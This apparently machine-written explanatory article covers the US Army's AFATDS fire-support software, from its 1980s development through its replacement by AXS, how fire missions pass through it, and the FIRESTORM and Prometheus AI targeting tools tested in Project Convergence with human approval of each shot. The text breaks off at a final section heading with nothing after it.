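# AFATDS, the US Army's Fire-Support Command System, and AI Targeting in Project Convergence

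## What AFATDS is, and its history from the 1980s to its replacement

The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, or AFATDS, is the software the US Army has used since the mid-1990s to plan, coordinate and direct artillery fire. It also covers mortars, rockets, naval guns and aircraft when they support troops on the ground. The military calls all of this fire support. In experiments that began in 2020, the Army connected AFATDS to AI tools that recommend which weapon should engage which target. The Army has been working on a successor, the Artillery Execution Suite, or AXS, since 2023.

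### Firing at a target the crew cannot see

Unlike a tank crew, an artillery crew usually can't see its target, which may be behind a ridge many kilometers away, so three groups share the work. An observer near the front finds the target and reports its location, though a drone or radar can also do this. A fire direction center, a small team that often works from the back of a truck, uses the report to calculate which way to point the barrel, how high to raise it, how much propellant to load, and how to set the fuze. The gun crew applies these settings and fires. If the first shells miss, the observer reports by how much and the center corrects the aim.

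At a range of 20 kilometers, an error of one degree in direction puts a shell about 350 meters off target. The calculation also has to account for wind, air temperature, the height of the target and wear in the barrel. Fire direction centers long did this work by hand with charts and protractors, a method that Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* describes as slow and prone to error. Someone also has to decide which guns should fire, with what ammunition and how many rounds, and make sure that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way. A competent officer can manage that on a map for one battery and one target, but for a whole division's guns and dozens of targets, the bookkeeping alone is reason to want a computer.

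Command and control is the work of gathering information, making decisions and passing orders to direct forces, along with the equipment used to do it. The sensor-to-shooter chain is the people and machines that carry target data from the sensor that detects a target to the weapon that engages it. The kill chain is the list of steps in an attack: find, locate, track, decide, engage, assess. AFATDS is a command-and-control system in the middle of both chains, between the observer and the gun.

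### TACFIRE and the long development of AFATDS

The Army had a gunnery computer in the 1960s, the Field Artillery Digital Automatic Computer. Paige Lanier, a retired captain who served with the 4th Infantry Division in Vietnam, said it was so slow that "two Soldiers could calculate faster than the electronics" (Rogers, 2025, *From Vietnam to the future*).

Its better-known successor was the Tactical Fire Direction System (TACFIRE), which the Army began issuing in the late 1970s. TACFIRE ran on central computers that units reached through remote terminals, and it helped staffs analyze targets, plan fires and choose which guns should shoot. At each battery, a separate Battery Computer System processed the missions. The Army bought 32 division sets, according to Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO (1986) also listed the Army's own complaints about the system: it needed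 large vehicles, shelters and generators, required too much operator training, and was vulnerable. Most light divisions (infantry, airborne and air assault) had no automated system because TACFIRE was too big and heavy for them to take along.

AFATDS was meant to be lighter and to spread the computing over many machines, so that one could take over when another moved or was destroyed. The Army signed the first contract, for a trial version, with Magnavox in May 1984, though some accounts date the system's development to 1989. By 1986 the contract's price had risen from $34 million to $46 million, where the Army capped it, and the estimate for developing and buying the whole system was above $2 billion. The Army planned to field AFATDS in 1990.

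That plan failed because of software problems. Magnavox was writing the program in Ada, and its compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, introduced errors. GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1987) also lists poorly documented modem software supplied by the government, a subcontractor's difficulty with the fire-planning module, and the temporary loss of about a fifth of the programmers. The trial version was running 14 months late. GAO warned that light divisions might get AFATDS three years late and heavy divisions five years late. *Army's AFATDS Passes Formal Qualifications Test* (Reed, 1989) reported that, according to the Army and Magnavox, the software passed its formal qualification test in February 1989 without major problems. The Army awarded the contract for full-scale development in April 1990.

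Four years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Milestone Review Process for the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System* (1994) concluded that AFATDS was still not ready for production. The program was planned in three versions. Version 1 was to match TACFIRE and add some functions, Version 2 was to replace it, and Version 3 was to automate everything, down to the aiming calculations. Only Version 1 was near completion, and the Marine Corps refused to field it because it handled close air support and naval gunfire too poorly. The two kinds of computer it ran on could not share a local network. The Army's own artillery school thought Version 1 was good enough for only one test unit, for a year.

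The Army was also unhappy, and in March 1994 it ordered Magnavox to stop work on Version 2 and finish Version 1. It also had a stopgap, the Initial Fire Support Automation System, which was TACFIRE rewritten for a small modern computer. The stopgap used 3 of that computer's 32 megabytes of memory, while AFATDS needed all 32. The Inspector General recommended canceling the production decision due that December, and the decision came a year late.

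Fielding of AFATDS in the ordinary sense began in 1996, though histories disagree about when the system entered service. Demarest (2023), in *US Army seeks industry input for overhaul of aging artillery software*, gives 1995. *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association, gives 1996, citing a manager at the contractor, and names the 1st Cavalry Division at Fort Hood, Texas, as the first unit. The official chronology in the US Army Communications-Electronics Command's *C4IEWS&IM Project Book Fiscal Year 1998* (1998) accounts for both dates. Operational testing ended in September 1995, the Army decided on production that December, and materiel release, the Army's formal clearance to issue equipment to units, followed in December 1996. The 1st Cavalry Division also hosted the 1995 test, according to an article of that year from ALSSA, a publisher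 of joint military doctrine, so its soldiers were using the software well before its release.

### In service

The released system served both the Army and the Marine Corps and had 27 functions, from fire planning to ammunition supply. One early problem was its link to the Army's intelligence software, which was supposed to send it targets. *Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, a 1998 page from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the standards for accepting targets "unworkable." An operator could not set different standards for moving and stationary targets of the same type, and the intelligence system did not send the location error or the time of detection. Getting it to send the right target type took a fifteen-step workaround. Both programs more or less worked, but passing data between them was a problem. The Army would give much the same reason for replacing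 AFATDS 25 years later.

Army and Marine units first used AFATDS in combat in Iraq in 2003. They had about 600 of the systems there and used them to direct more than 35,000 rounds, 857 rockets and 453 long-range missiles. By then Raytheon had taken over the work in Fort Wayne, Indiana, where Magnavox had begun it. AFCEA reports that Raytheon sent 26 employees with the troops and that users returned 107 comments and requests. When units wanted to send AFATDS data over a particular high-frequency radio, for example, engineers wrote the addition and shipped it on a compact disc within two weeks. Version 6.4, which followed, added more data on the position of friendly units and more automatic checks against firing on them.

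Foreign armies also bought the system. The U.S. Army's *Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (2013), an entry in its yearly weapons handbook, names Australia, Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Portugal, Taiwan and Turkey as buyers. AFCEA's article lists German, Italian, French and British forces as users, probably because of a misunderstanding. Germany, France and Britain had their own fire-support systems that could exchange data with AFATDS, and the Army's handbook does not list any of the four countries as buyers.

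In 2013, AFATDS was in use in Afghanistan, version 6.8 was under contract, and a move to Windows was planned. The Army asked for bids on version 7.0 in March 2016. Shephard Media's *US Army awards AFATDS 7.0 contract* says the contract covered the system's architecture and new functions, for both the Army and the Marine Corps.

### Why the Army decided to replace it

In November 2023 the Army asked industry for ideas on overhauling AFATDS. Demarest quotes a statement in which Colonel Matt Paul, a project manager in the office responsible, called the existing capability robust but not designed for the kind of data sharing the Army would need. The Army also wanted to use several companies instead of relying on one, as it had before. Two months later, the Army official Mark Kitz was considering commercial products for the overhaul, according to *Kitz eyes commercial software to coordinate US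 Army firepower* (Demarest, 2024).

Kress and Castillo (2025), writing from inside the program office, make the case most fully in *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade*. They call AFATDS "monolithic", meaning that it is one large piece of software that takes a long time to update. The 2003 fix took only two weeks, but adding a radio link is a much smaller job than changing how the program stores and shares its data. Operators also needed 120 hours of training, and the office had orders to cut this to 40 or less. The Army had made the same complaint about TACFIRE forty years earlier.

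Soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, complained to a local newspaper, The Gazette, that AFATDS could fail at many points and sometimes took 45 minutes to restart (*Fort Carson starts testing new Army-wide communications system*, 2025). Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the 4th Infantry Division there, told Defense News in an interview published by Army Times that troubleshooting was a normal part of operating the system.

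Such delays mattered less in Iraq and Afghanistan, where guns often stayed in one place for months and the enemy had little artillery to fire back. American officers learned from the war in Ukraine that a battery has to move within seven or eight minutes of firing or come under fire itself. Colonel Charlie Brown, the 4th Infantry Division's artillery commander, said in Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) that AFATDS had served well in a mostly static counterinsurgency, but that for the faster war he expected, "we don't think AFATDS can get there."

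### AXS, from usability test to live fire

AXS runs on the Tactical Assault Kit, government-owned software that many soldiers already know, much as an app runs on a phone. On July 16, 2024, soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division's artillery at Fort Drum, New York, tried AXS for the first time. Without giving them formal guidance, testers asked them to do tasks such as adding units, creating a target and installing plug-ins, and watched where they got stuck. Most worked out how to use it, and the soldiers offered more than 40 suggestions, including a search function and alphabetical drop-down lists. Some said AXS was ten times faster than AFATDS, but this was an impression from a test of menus and screens. Kress and Castillo, who report it, both worked for the office developing the software.

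At that stage AXS could not yet command a weapon. The developers had concentrated on coordination tasks such as creating targets, until Army leaders told them to work on sending firing data to a launcher. In May 2025, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, AXS sent a mission to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The U.S. Army described this as AXS's first "end-to-end" mission, but it was a dry fire, in which the crew follows the whole procedure without launching a rocket. The mission data also passed through AFATDS before reaching AXS. The Army planned to fire a practice rocket that summer and a cannon early in 2026.

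From September 14 to 18, 2025, the 4th Infantry Division held Ivy Sting 1, the first in a series of exercises to test Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new set of networks, shared data and applications, including AXS. The software, still a beta version, arrived on a Sunday night. According to the U.S. Army's *‘It’s about lethal formations’*, soldiers trained on it the next day and used it that night to fire an M777 howitzer, earlier in the week than planned.

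During the exercise, the division engaged one target with AFATDS and one with AXS. The widely quoted comparison between them came from dry runs a few days before the official live fire. AFATDS had a problem with how it counts days, and its users spent more than two hours troubleshooting. The same day, the crew using AXS was online before soldiers had finished digging in the spades, the metal blades that anchor a howitzer against its recoil.

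The contrast is striking, but it rests on thin evidence. The two hours reflect one fault on one day, and nobody has published how often such faults occur or how long AFATDS takes to set up when nothing goes wrong. AXS also had the advantage of civilian contractors at Fort Carson, who worked directly with the soldiers on the new system. Officials told Breaking Defense that they meant to validate AXS rather than stress it. Ivy Sting 1 also did not require choosing among several weapons, which is much of what fire-support software is for. It did show that AXS could take a real mission through to a fired shell, which the system had not done four months earlier.

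At Ivy Sting 2, a later exercise, the division ran more than one artillery piece at a time, as Ellis told reporters in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control*. At Ivy Sting 3, on December 11, 2025, the 2nd Battalion, 77th Field Artillery, which had also fired in September, held another M777 live fire. *Ivy Sting III* (Cruz, 2025), a soldier's video for the division's public affairs office, presents the live fire as a demonstration of how units can use AXS and the rest of NGC2. Two days before the live fire, a sergeant briefed the commander of a Colorado National Guard artillery battalion on what AXS does (Nguyen, 2025, *Ivy Sting III*). The captions for both are publicity material and give no information on how many missions AXS handled in December, how quickly it handled them, or whether it failed at any.

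Development continued into 2026. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* reports that a fire control officer in the division said the artillery would assess a "containerized" AXS for the first time at Ivy Mass, the large rehearsal planned for that spring. This version is packaged to run on different kinds of hardware.

### Who still uses AFATDS

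On September 17, 2025, Lanier, the Vietnam veteran, pulled the lanyard on what the 4th Infantry Division called its last AFATDS round. The Gazette, reporting from the range that day, described AFATDS as "still used across the Army," and the division's change of software did not affect the Marine Corps or the foreign armies that had bought the system. Rogers, writing for the Army, says that Lanier helped to "close the book" on AFATDS, which is perhaps true for that division.

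Eleven months later, the Army was describing NGC2 as ready to scale (Terrill, 2026, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*). This implies that the rollout was not yet complete, so AFATDS very probably remained in service with much of the force in August 2026. It is unclear how many units had stopped using AFATDS by the end of the year.

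## How a fire mission passes through AFATDS

A fire mission is one order to engage one target, and it lasts from the first request to the report that firing has ended. AFATDS handles it as a series of digital messages between the observer, several headquarters and the guns. The steps predate AFATDS. According to *Delivery of Fires*, a chapter of an Army manual from the TACFIRE years, artillery units find a target, work out how to attack it, convert the request into gun data and fire, whether they work by hand or by computer.

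### The observer's request

The observer sends the request from a vehicle terminal or a handheld device. The U.S. Army's *Ft. Sill Artillery Soldiers test updates to advanced high-tech targeting systems* describes the handheld software, Precision Fires-Dismounted, as a plug-in that lets an observer start a digital call for fire.

The request gives the target's coordinates, which the observer can take from a digital map, along with a description ("two rocket launchers, parked") and the effect wanted, such as destroying the target or hiding it behind smoke. The observer also chooses the timing. "When ready" means the guns fire as soon as they can, while "at my command" means the crew loads and waits, so the observer can still cancel the mission at the last moment.

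Lieutenant Colonel James Nemec and Colonel Thomas Caldwell, who trained units at the Army's National Training Center in California, described the rest of the route in the Army artillery magazine FA Journal (2021). The message passes through AFATDS stations at successive headquarters, where the software checks it against the rules in force. Operators can also set it to stop at a station. It reaches the guns as an order. Radars and intelligence systems can report some targets directly to a headquarters, higher up the chain.

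### Checking the target against the commander's rules

AFATDS compares each new target with rules that the staff entered beforehand. Staffs write the main rules in tables, and the U.S. Army targeting manual *FM 3-60 (FM 6-20-10)* includes examples. The high-payoff target list ranks the kinds of target whose loss would help the commander most. Target selection standards set how recent and how precise a report must be before anyone acts on it. The attack guidance matrix sets out how and when to attack each kind of target. In 1998 these standards covered 13 categories and 96 types of target, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

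The mission then gets a place in the queue. Boutelle and Filak (1996), in *AFATDS*, explained that the software replaced "first in, first out" processing and moved important targets to the front. If a report of a truck arrives at 10:00 and one of a rocket launcher at 10:05, the launcher can go first. Boutelle, the Army's project manager for the system, and Filak, who worked for a contractor, also reported that AFATDS processed missions in only 10 to 50 percent of the time allowed by Army training standards, but they gave no details of the tests.

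The software also checks the target's location and the path of the shell or missile against restrictions that staffs draw on the digital map. These may include an area around a friendly patrol where nobody may fire, a boundary beyond which another unit has to agree to the fire, or a corridor for aircraft. Someone also has to notice when two observers have reported the same launcher, or the artillery may fire at it twice.

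Major Dan Hughes's 1995 paper *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* follows one mission through these checks. An intelligence system reports an enemy missile to a corps headquarters. AFATDS looks it up on the high-payoff list and picks a weapon, but the weapon's path would cross an air corridor, so an amber warning appears on the operator's screen. The operator has to click "OK" before the software sends a request to the Army's liaison team at the air operations center, where the target appears with a handshake icon. The liaison operator approves or denies the request, and if it is approved, AFATDS sends the mission to the firing unit.

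Hughes also wrote that in the "optimum system" the corps operator would not have to intervene. Operators set the conditions under which a mission stops for review, so a commander can insist on approving every mission or let those that meet certain criteria go forward automatically. Boutelle and Filak wrote that against tactical missiles such as Scuds, the software could match a weapon with a target "in seconds and without human intervention."

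People had written the criteria and a crew still had to fire the weapon, but nobody at the headquarters would have looked at that particular target before the order went out. The Army had this option more than twenty years before it brought AI tools to Project Convergence.

### Choosing the unit and the ammunition

Battalion fire direction centers and the headquarters above them handle tactical fire direction, which means deciding which unit fires, with what ammunition, how many rounds and when. AFATDS helps with weapon-target pairing, which is choosing an available weapon for each target. According to Boutelle and Filak, the software considers whether each weapon is working, what ammunition it has, how effective that ammunition would be, and any limits the commander has set, such as an order that one unit save its shells. The software then generates an order to fire.

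Suppose that three batteries might fire at an enemy rocket launcher. The numbers here are illustrative, and AFATDS takes more into account than this.

| Battery | Distance to target | Maximum range | Ammunition on hand | Needed for this target | Left afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (howitzers) | 18 km | 22 km | 60 shells | 24 | 36 |
| B (howitzers) | 25 km | 22 km | 100 shells | 24 | 76 |
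| C (rockets) | 35 km | 70 km | 12 rockets | 4 | 8 |

All three batteries are ready to fire. The commander's rule is to use howitzers where possible and save the rockets. Battery B is out of range, so the software excludes it. A and C could both do the job, but A has howitzers, so it fires 24 shells.

Now the commander expects to need A's guns for an infantry attack that afternoon and orders A to keep at least 40 shells. Firing 24 would leave it with 36, so the software rules out A, and C fires four rockets. If the commander also wants C to keep ten rockets for enemy air defenses, the software rules out C too, because it would have only eight left. No battery then qualifies, and the operator has to get a rule relaxed, ask for an aircraft or leave the launcher alone. The three cases differ only in the commander's rules.

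Each step in this example compares two numbers or looks something up in a table, so an officer could check the result by hand. This is rule-based automation, which is much older than the machine learning in recent targeting tools, which derive their rules from data. Its drawback is that the program follows its rules even when they make no sense. It would save A's shells for the infantry attack even if the launcher were about to hit the infantry, unless someone had entered a rule for that case.

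### Calculating the aim

The order then goes to the firing unit's own fire direction center, which turns it into settings for the gun, a step called technical fire direction. Captain Jennifer Melfi, the fire control officer of the 4th Infantry Division's artillery, lists the gunnery manual's inputs for this step in FA Journal (2021). Besides locations and weather, they include propellant temperature, shell weight and muzzle velocity, the shell's speed as it leaves the barrel. Warm propellant burns faster and throws a shell farther, while a worn barrel slows the shell down. A system called Profiler automatically sends wind and other weather data to AFATDS, according to the U.S. Army's *Next-generation fires systems improve mission command, boost lethality*.

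In 1996 a separate computer at the battery still calculated the guns' aim. By 2021 AFATDS did this, but only at stations that held data on the guns. If a battery's center can't calculate the aim, the battalion's center can, according to *FM 6-30*, a U.S. Marine Corps manual for observers.

The crew applies the resulting settings. If the target is out of range, the calculation yields no solution and the mission stops. Anyone at the guns who sees something unsafe can also call a halt.

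After the guns fire, messages go back to the observer. "Shot" means a shell is on its way, "splash" means it is about to land, and "rounds complete" means the guns have fired the number ordered. The observer then corrects the aim and asks for more rounds, or ends the mission.

### The staff around the software

In a division, several groups handle a target before it reaches a fire direction center. Breaking Defense described the route at Fort Carson in September 2025. A target appears on the Army's intelligence data platform and goes to the strike cell, where intelligence and artillery staff vet it, mostly by hand. They nominate it to the Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell, or JAGIC, which manages the division's airspace and chooses the means of attack. This might be an aircraft, artillery or something that does no physical damage, such as jamming. If the JAGIC chooses artillery, the Fire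 Control Element picks the artillery unit with the best position and the most rounds. That unit's fire direction center calculates the aim, and the howitzer fires.

The JAGIC also has to keep shells away from aircraft. According to Melfi, in Warfighter 21-02, a simulated exercise, the same division's JAGIC cleared the air above a set altitude and the artillery headquarters cleared the air below it, so someone had to know how high each shell or rocket would climb. The Fire Control Element's copy of AFATDS held no gun data and couldn't calculate this. A battalion could have worked out the firing solution and sent the height back, but that took time, so the team used reference sheets that gave a rough height for each range.

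Majors Christopher Thornton, Michael Benner and Jeremy Crallie, who observed Warfighter exercises as trainers, report average times in the same issue of FA Journal. Units took about two minutes to detect an enemy artillery system with a sensor, and another nine to clear the airspace and process the mission. Most of the enemy's artillery could pack up and leave in under ten minutes, so on these averages many of the shells would have landed on empty ground.

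Most of the nine minutes probably went to people reading, checking and waiting for each other's answers, since a computer needs only seconds to match a weapon with a target. The three majors do not say how much of the time went to clearing the airspace, and Breaking Defense gives no times for the handovers at Fort Carson.

As one remedy, the 1st Cavalry Division put intelligence analysts in its artillery headquarters, where they could track enemy batteries as they moved without waiting for the division's main command post. In practice exercises, its artillery destroyed 75 to 90 percent of the enemy's firing systems within 36 hours. In the Warfighter exercise that followed, it did not reach 75 percent in that time, but the enemy had to switch from massed fire to harassing fire.

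### Where missions go wrong

AFATDS can only work with the data it has, and unit locations go out of date quickly. Suppose battery B in the example had moved four kilometers closer to the target, but nobody had updated its position in the system. It would be 21 kilometers away, within range and with plenty of shells, but the software would still rule it out.

The 4th Infantry Division had the opposite problem in Warfighter 21-02. The Fire Control Element, which had five to nine battalions to follow, tracked each battalion's fire direction center instead of its firing platoons, which were often three or four kilometers away. As a result, it ordered platoons to fire at targets they couldn't reach with the ammunition it had specified. For the rocket units, a difference of a few kilometers could mean using a very scarce longer-range type of ammunition instead of a plentiful one. The platoons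 caught the mistake when they did their own calculations, but this took time.

A wrong target location is harder to catch because the guns may well be able to hit it. If an operator enters the target's altitude as 200 meters lower than it is, a shell coming down at 45 degrees will land about 200 meters short on level ground, and nothing in the gun data will look odd. Operators also "have a lot of information that they have to process very quickly," someone involved in improving the software told Kress and Castillo.

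Some errors come from settings. AFATDS stations have distribution lists that control which information they send to which other stations, so that nobody gets more than they need. If a headquarters enters a new no-fire area and its list leaves out one battalion, that battalion's computer lacks the information to give a warning. Lieutenant Colonel Samuel Linn, Major Nathan Levy and First Lieutenant Matthew Eden, who ran weekly training for an artillery battalion and the brigade it supported, described in FA Journal how they had soldiers practice for this. Every device sent out a restriction, and the trainers checked that all the others received it. They also reset the operators' distribution settings on purpose and had the operators fix them.

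The rules themselves can be badly set or too crude. In the 1990s, for example, AFATDS could not treat moving and stationary targets differently. A ten-minute-old report of a parked truck may still be good, but a report of a moving truck is nearly worthless by then. A strict limit on the age of reports therefore rejects good reports of parked trucks, while a loose limit wastes shells on trucks that have moved on.

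The digital chain often did not work. Nemec and Caldwell found that units at the National Training Center had a full set of equipment but had trouble keeping observers connected to the guns, and quickly went back to voice radio. Someone then has to type in the coordinates by hand, which is slower and adds another chance for error.

They put much of this down to training and maintenance. Soldiers first learned to call for fire with a map and a radio, and those who gave up on the digital equipment early never mastered it and assumed it did not work. The Army's readiness reports also hid the problem because they counted an observers' armored vehicle as fully working if it ran, even if its targeting equipment was broken.

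Linn's unit tested the chain from the observers' handheld devices to the howitzers as part of its Monday maintenance. Each observer's device had to send a mission to the guns and get the replies back, and if this failed, soldiers had to find the faulty part. One soldier traced a failure to the power supply in a hub, and within six months the Army was issuing a new cable. The program's organizers said it made the chain much more reliable, but after two years they still did not consider the problem solved.

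Links to other headquarters' software were another weak point. In Korea, American forces also used the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System (JADOCS), a program for coordinating targets among the services. The Army wanted to move JADOCS's functions into AFATDS. Chief Warrant Officer Christopher Thompson, the senior targeting officer of an artillery brigade there in 2015 and 2016, argued against this in Fires, another Army magazine. Thompson wrote that three exercises had exposed gaps in how AFATDS handled large numbers of missions, but gave no mission counts or failure rates.

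Thompson also lists the findings of a November 2016 review by the manager of both programs and officials from Fort Sill, home of the Army's artillery school. The review found that AFATDS and JADOCS used different abbreviations, and that AFATDS was less efficient than the military's specialized software at working out which munitions a target required. The web version of AFATDS gave users too many permissions and did not attach a digital signature to their actions, which would make it harder to establish afterward who had approved a mission.

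## What AI added in Project Convergence, 2020 to 2026

Project Convergence is a series of experiments in which the US Army tries to connect sensors, software and weapons that it developed separately. Army Futures Command, the headquarters in charge of modernization, held the first one at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in August and September 2020. The main aim was to cut the minutes staffs spend passing target data from one system to the next. A senior Army leader said in The National Interest's *Firestorm* that the Army had not gone there "for a precision-fires exercise."

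The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022) reports that about 500 people took part and gives September 1 as the last day. That date must be a mistake, since reporters watched live firing on September 23. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* (2020) counts 34 new technologies in the final demonstration, an imaginary land invasion set in 2035. Software engineers worked alongside the soldiers in the desert and rewrote code every night. In *Project Convergence* (2021), General John Murray, who led the command, and Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hagner thought the same revisions would have taken months if the laboratories had worked separately.

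### From a satellite to a cannon

A reporter for C4ISRNET (2020), a defense technology publication, followed one engagement. Satellites in low orbit photographed the battlefield and sent the images to a ground station in Washington State, more than 1,300 miles from Yuma. An AI program there, Prometheus, combined the data and marked possible targets, which appeared on the digital map of the Tactical Assault Kit, the software on which AXS now runs. A second AI program, FIRESTORM, worked inside the Tactical Assault Kit and recommended a weapon, the Extended-Range Cannon Artillery, a prototype howitzer. Operators approved the choice, and the gun fired at a target 40 kilometers away.

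Prometheus was the least mature part of this chain. The Army had received its first version in 2019, and an official at Yuma said its accuracy was still improving. In some engagements, operators sent a drone to check what Prometheus had marked.

Aviation Week instead reports that a person at the ground station sent the data for the first cannon shot, and that FIRESTORM was used for a later one, which hit a rocket launcher about 56 kilometers away. The order of events is therefore uncertain, but both reporters describe a cannon shot that followed a FIRESTORM recommendation.

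Parts of the event failed. One drone was passing target data to another when the link dropped, and the second drone's bomb missed. A video feed showed a target still standing after a weapon fired. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the event, called the vehicle-recognition software "brittle" and said it needed more training data, especially for use on the move over rough ground.

### What FIRESTORM did

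Engineers in New Jersey had been working on FIRESTORM for a couple of years when Coffman gave the project scientists and money. The program takes in the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. Fox News reports that it also uses weather and video. FIRESTORM then ranks the targets, recommends a weapon for each, and updates everyone's map with the positions of friendly and enemy forces.

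FIRESTORM also keeps two weapons from engaging the same target. When two observers report the same launcher, staffs who notice the duplication normally resolve it by phone. FIRESTORM recommends weapons for all the units at once, so it can assign one battery and leave the rest free. C4ISRNET does not explain how FIRESTORM determines whether two reports describe the same launcher, which is the hard part if their coordinates differ by a hundred meters.

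Little is public about FIRESTORM's algorithm. In AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021), Ketula Patel, the program's manager, described it as a decision tree with "many, many factors." A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next question, for example whether a weapon is in range and then whether it has the right ammunition. Murray and Hagner write that FIRESTORM also uses machine learning to assess targets. The Army has not said which questions are in the tree, how much weight each factor gets, or which parts come from data and which from rules engineers wrote.

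Patel also said that the system had only one "decision node" in 2020 and would have many more in 2021. If a decision node is a branching point in the tree, the Yuma version was very simple. The term could also mean a place where the software was running, although AFCEA took Patel to mean that the new version would consider more factors.

AFATDS was already matching weapons with targets in seconds in the 1990s, so quicker matching can't account for much of the time saved at Yuma. More of it probably came from connecting the systems, so that data went from the satellite to the map to the weapon without anyone retyping it. FIRESTORM also chose among a wider mix of weapons than an artillery headquarters usually controls, including the guns on combat vehicles.

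### The link to AFATDS

Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* reports that FIRESTORM can pass targeting data directly to weapons' fire control systems, including AFATDS. The article shows that the Army had built this link, or at least said it had, but does not describe a mission in which FIRESTORM sent data to AFATDS and a gun then fired.

C4ISRNET describes a shot, but not the software between the operator's approval and the gun. Aviation Week reports only that a fire command was processed at Yuma and sent to the cannon. AFATDS is the most likely candidate because, according to the U.S. Army, it was the only tool that could send a real fire mission to cannon and rocket launchers until AXS did so in May 2025. But the gun at Yuma was a prototype with engineers around it, and they may have sent the command another way that day.

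### Who approved the shots

The Army required a person to approve each engagement. When a Breaking Defense reporter suggested that the AI might fire the weapons itself, Coffman answered, "That is nowhere on the scope." Before any artillery mission, a person had to confirm that the detected force was an enemy or a threat.

The rule worked differently for different weapons. Some trucks at Yuma carried guns that a soldier inside aimed with a screen and joystick. FIRESTORM could turn such a gun toward a target, and the soldier looked through the sights and decided whether to pull the trigger. An artillery crew never sees its target, so the person confirming it had to rely on the images and data in the system, or on a drone. Operators could then accept FIRESTORM's recommendation with a few clicks. Neither Breaking Defense nor C4ISRNET reports how long operators looked at a target before accepting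 a recommendation, or how often they rejected one.

### The speed claims

The best-known result from Yuma is that the Army cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Other officials gave different figures. Lieutenant General James Richardson, then acting head of Army Futures Command, did so after the 2021 event in a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, which published it as *Project Convergence*.

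| Source | Before | With the new systems | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | From collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage |
| Breaking Defense | "Tens of minutes" | "Seconds" | From detecting a target to destroying it |
| Murray and Hagner | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds | A call-for-fire mission |
| AFCEA | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds | Relaying data back to the troops |
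| CSIS | 14 minutes on average | "Seconds" | From seeing a target to rounds landing on it |

Coffman gave the Breaking Defense figure while the Army was still collecting data "to get an exact number." The later figures are more exact but disagree slightly, with one at 32 seconds and another under 30. They also cover different parts of the kill chain. A time of 20 seconds can't include the shell's flight on the 40-kilometer shot, because the shell would have to average 2,000 meters per second, far faster than a howitzer can fire one. C4ISRNET reports that identifying the target and sending the orders took less time than the shell's flight.

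Richardson's 14-minute figure comes from observing units at the National Training Center and covers the time until the shell lands. The 20-second figure covers only the time until the order goes out, so the two are not directly comparable.

It is also unclear how much checking fits into 20 seconds. An operator can look at an image in that time, but only if a drone is already overhead. Nor is it clear how well FIRESTORM cleared the airspace. Murray and Hagner say that it handled this too, while Patel listed it the same year among the functions the team still wanted to refine. At a proving ground, the Army can keep other aircraft away before a test begins, whereas a division in combat has to find out where they are.

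The time depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays the data passed through, and none of the figures has a counterpart for a jammed network. Fox News reports that the process took as little as 20 seconds "in some cases," which suggests that this was the best time, not the average. None of the sources in the table gives the number of missions timed, the spread of the results, or how often Prometheus marked the wrong thing or FIRESTORM recommended the wrong weapon. When AFCEA asked about the benefit of choosing the best weapon, Patel said, "Right now, we don't have quantified data."

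A large time saving is still plausible, since software can speed up the handovers that probably took most of the nine minutes in the Warfighter exercises. The Yuma figures show how fast the connected machines could pass a target along when engineers were on hand to fix them. They are much weaker evidence of how long an ordinary staff would take, or whether it would hit the right target.

### FIRESTORM in 2021 and 2022

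The second Project Convergence, held from October 12 to about November 10, 2021, was much bigger, with around 7,000 people and 107 technologies by the Congressional Research Service's count. According to AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021), soldiers were to use FIRESTORM themselves for the first time, and its developers were connecting it to about 20 other systems, including the Abrams tank and an Air Force command-and-control network.

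In the CSIS discussion, the officers who ran the event talked mostly about the network. On some days, vehicles and soldiers reporting their own positions used 96 percent of the bandwidth, leaving little for target data. The services' equipment used at least 24 message formats. The Army also deliberately cut off satellite links, GPS and parts of the radio spectrum, generally on Fridays. Richardson admitted that this "did have an effect" but gave no numbers.

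Colonel Toby Magsig, who planned the event, said the services had no standard message for reporting that a target had been destroyed. Without that report, software like FIRESTORM may keep recommending shots at the target until the ammunition runs out. Magsig's team drafted a format for the message while still in the desert.

For 2022, the Army planned to bring in allied forces, and Patel's team planned simulations to measure how good FIRESTORM's choices were. The results do not seem to be public. *The Army's Project Convergence Takes Targeting to the Speed of Light*, an undated article in The National Interest, describes the experiments as already multinational and still puts FIRESTORM at the center of them.

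It's unclear what happened to FIRESTORM after that. In 2021 it was still a research project, and it does not appear to have since become a program of record, the status that gives a system its own long-term funding. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), a report on the sixth large Project Convergence event, mentions AI applications but not FIRESTORM. The Army may have dropped it or moved parts of it into other software.

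### Maven's route to the guns

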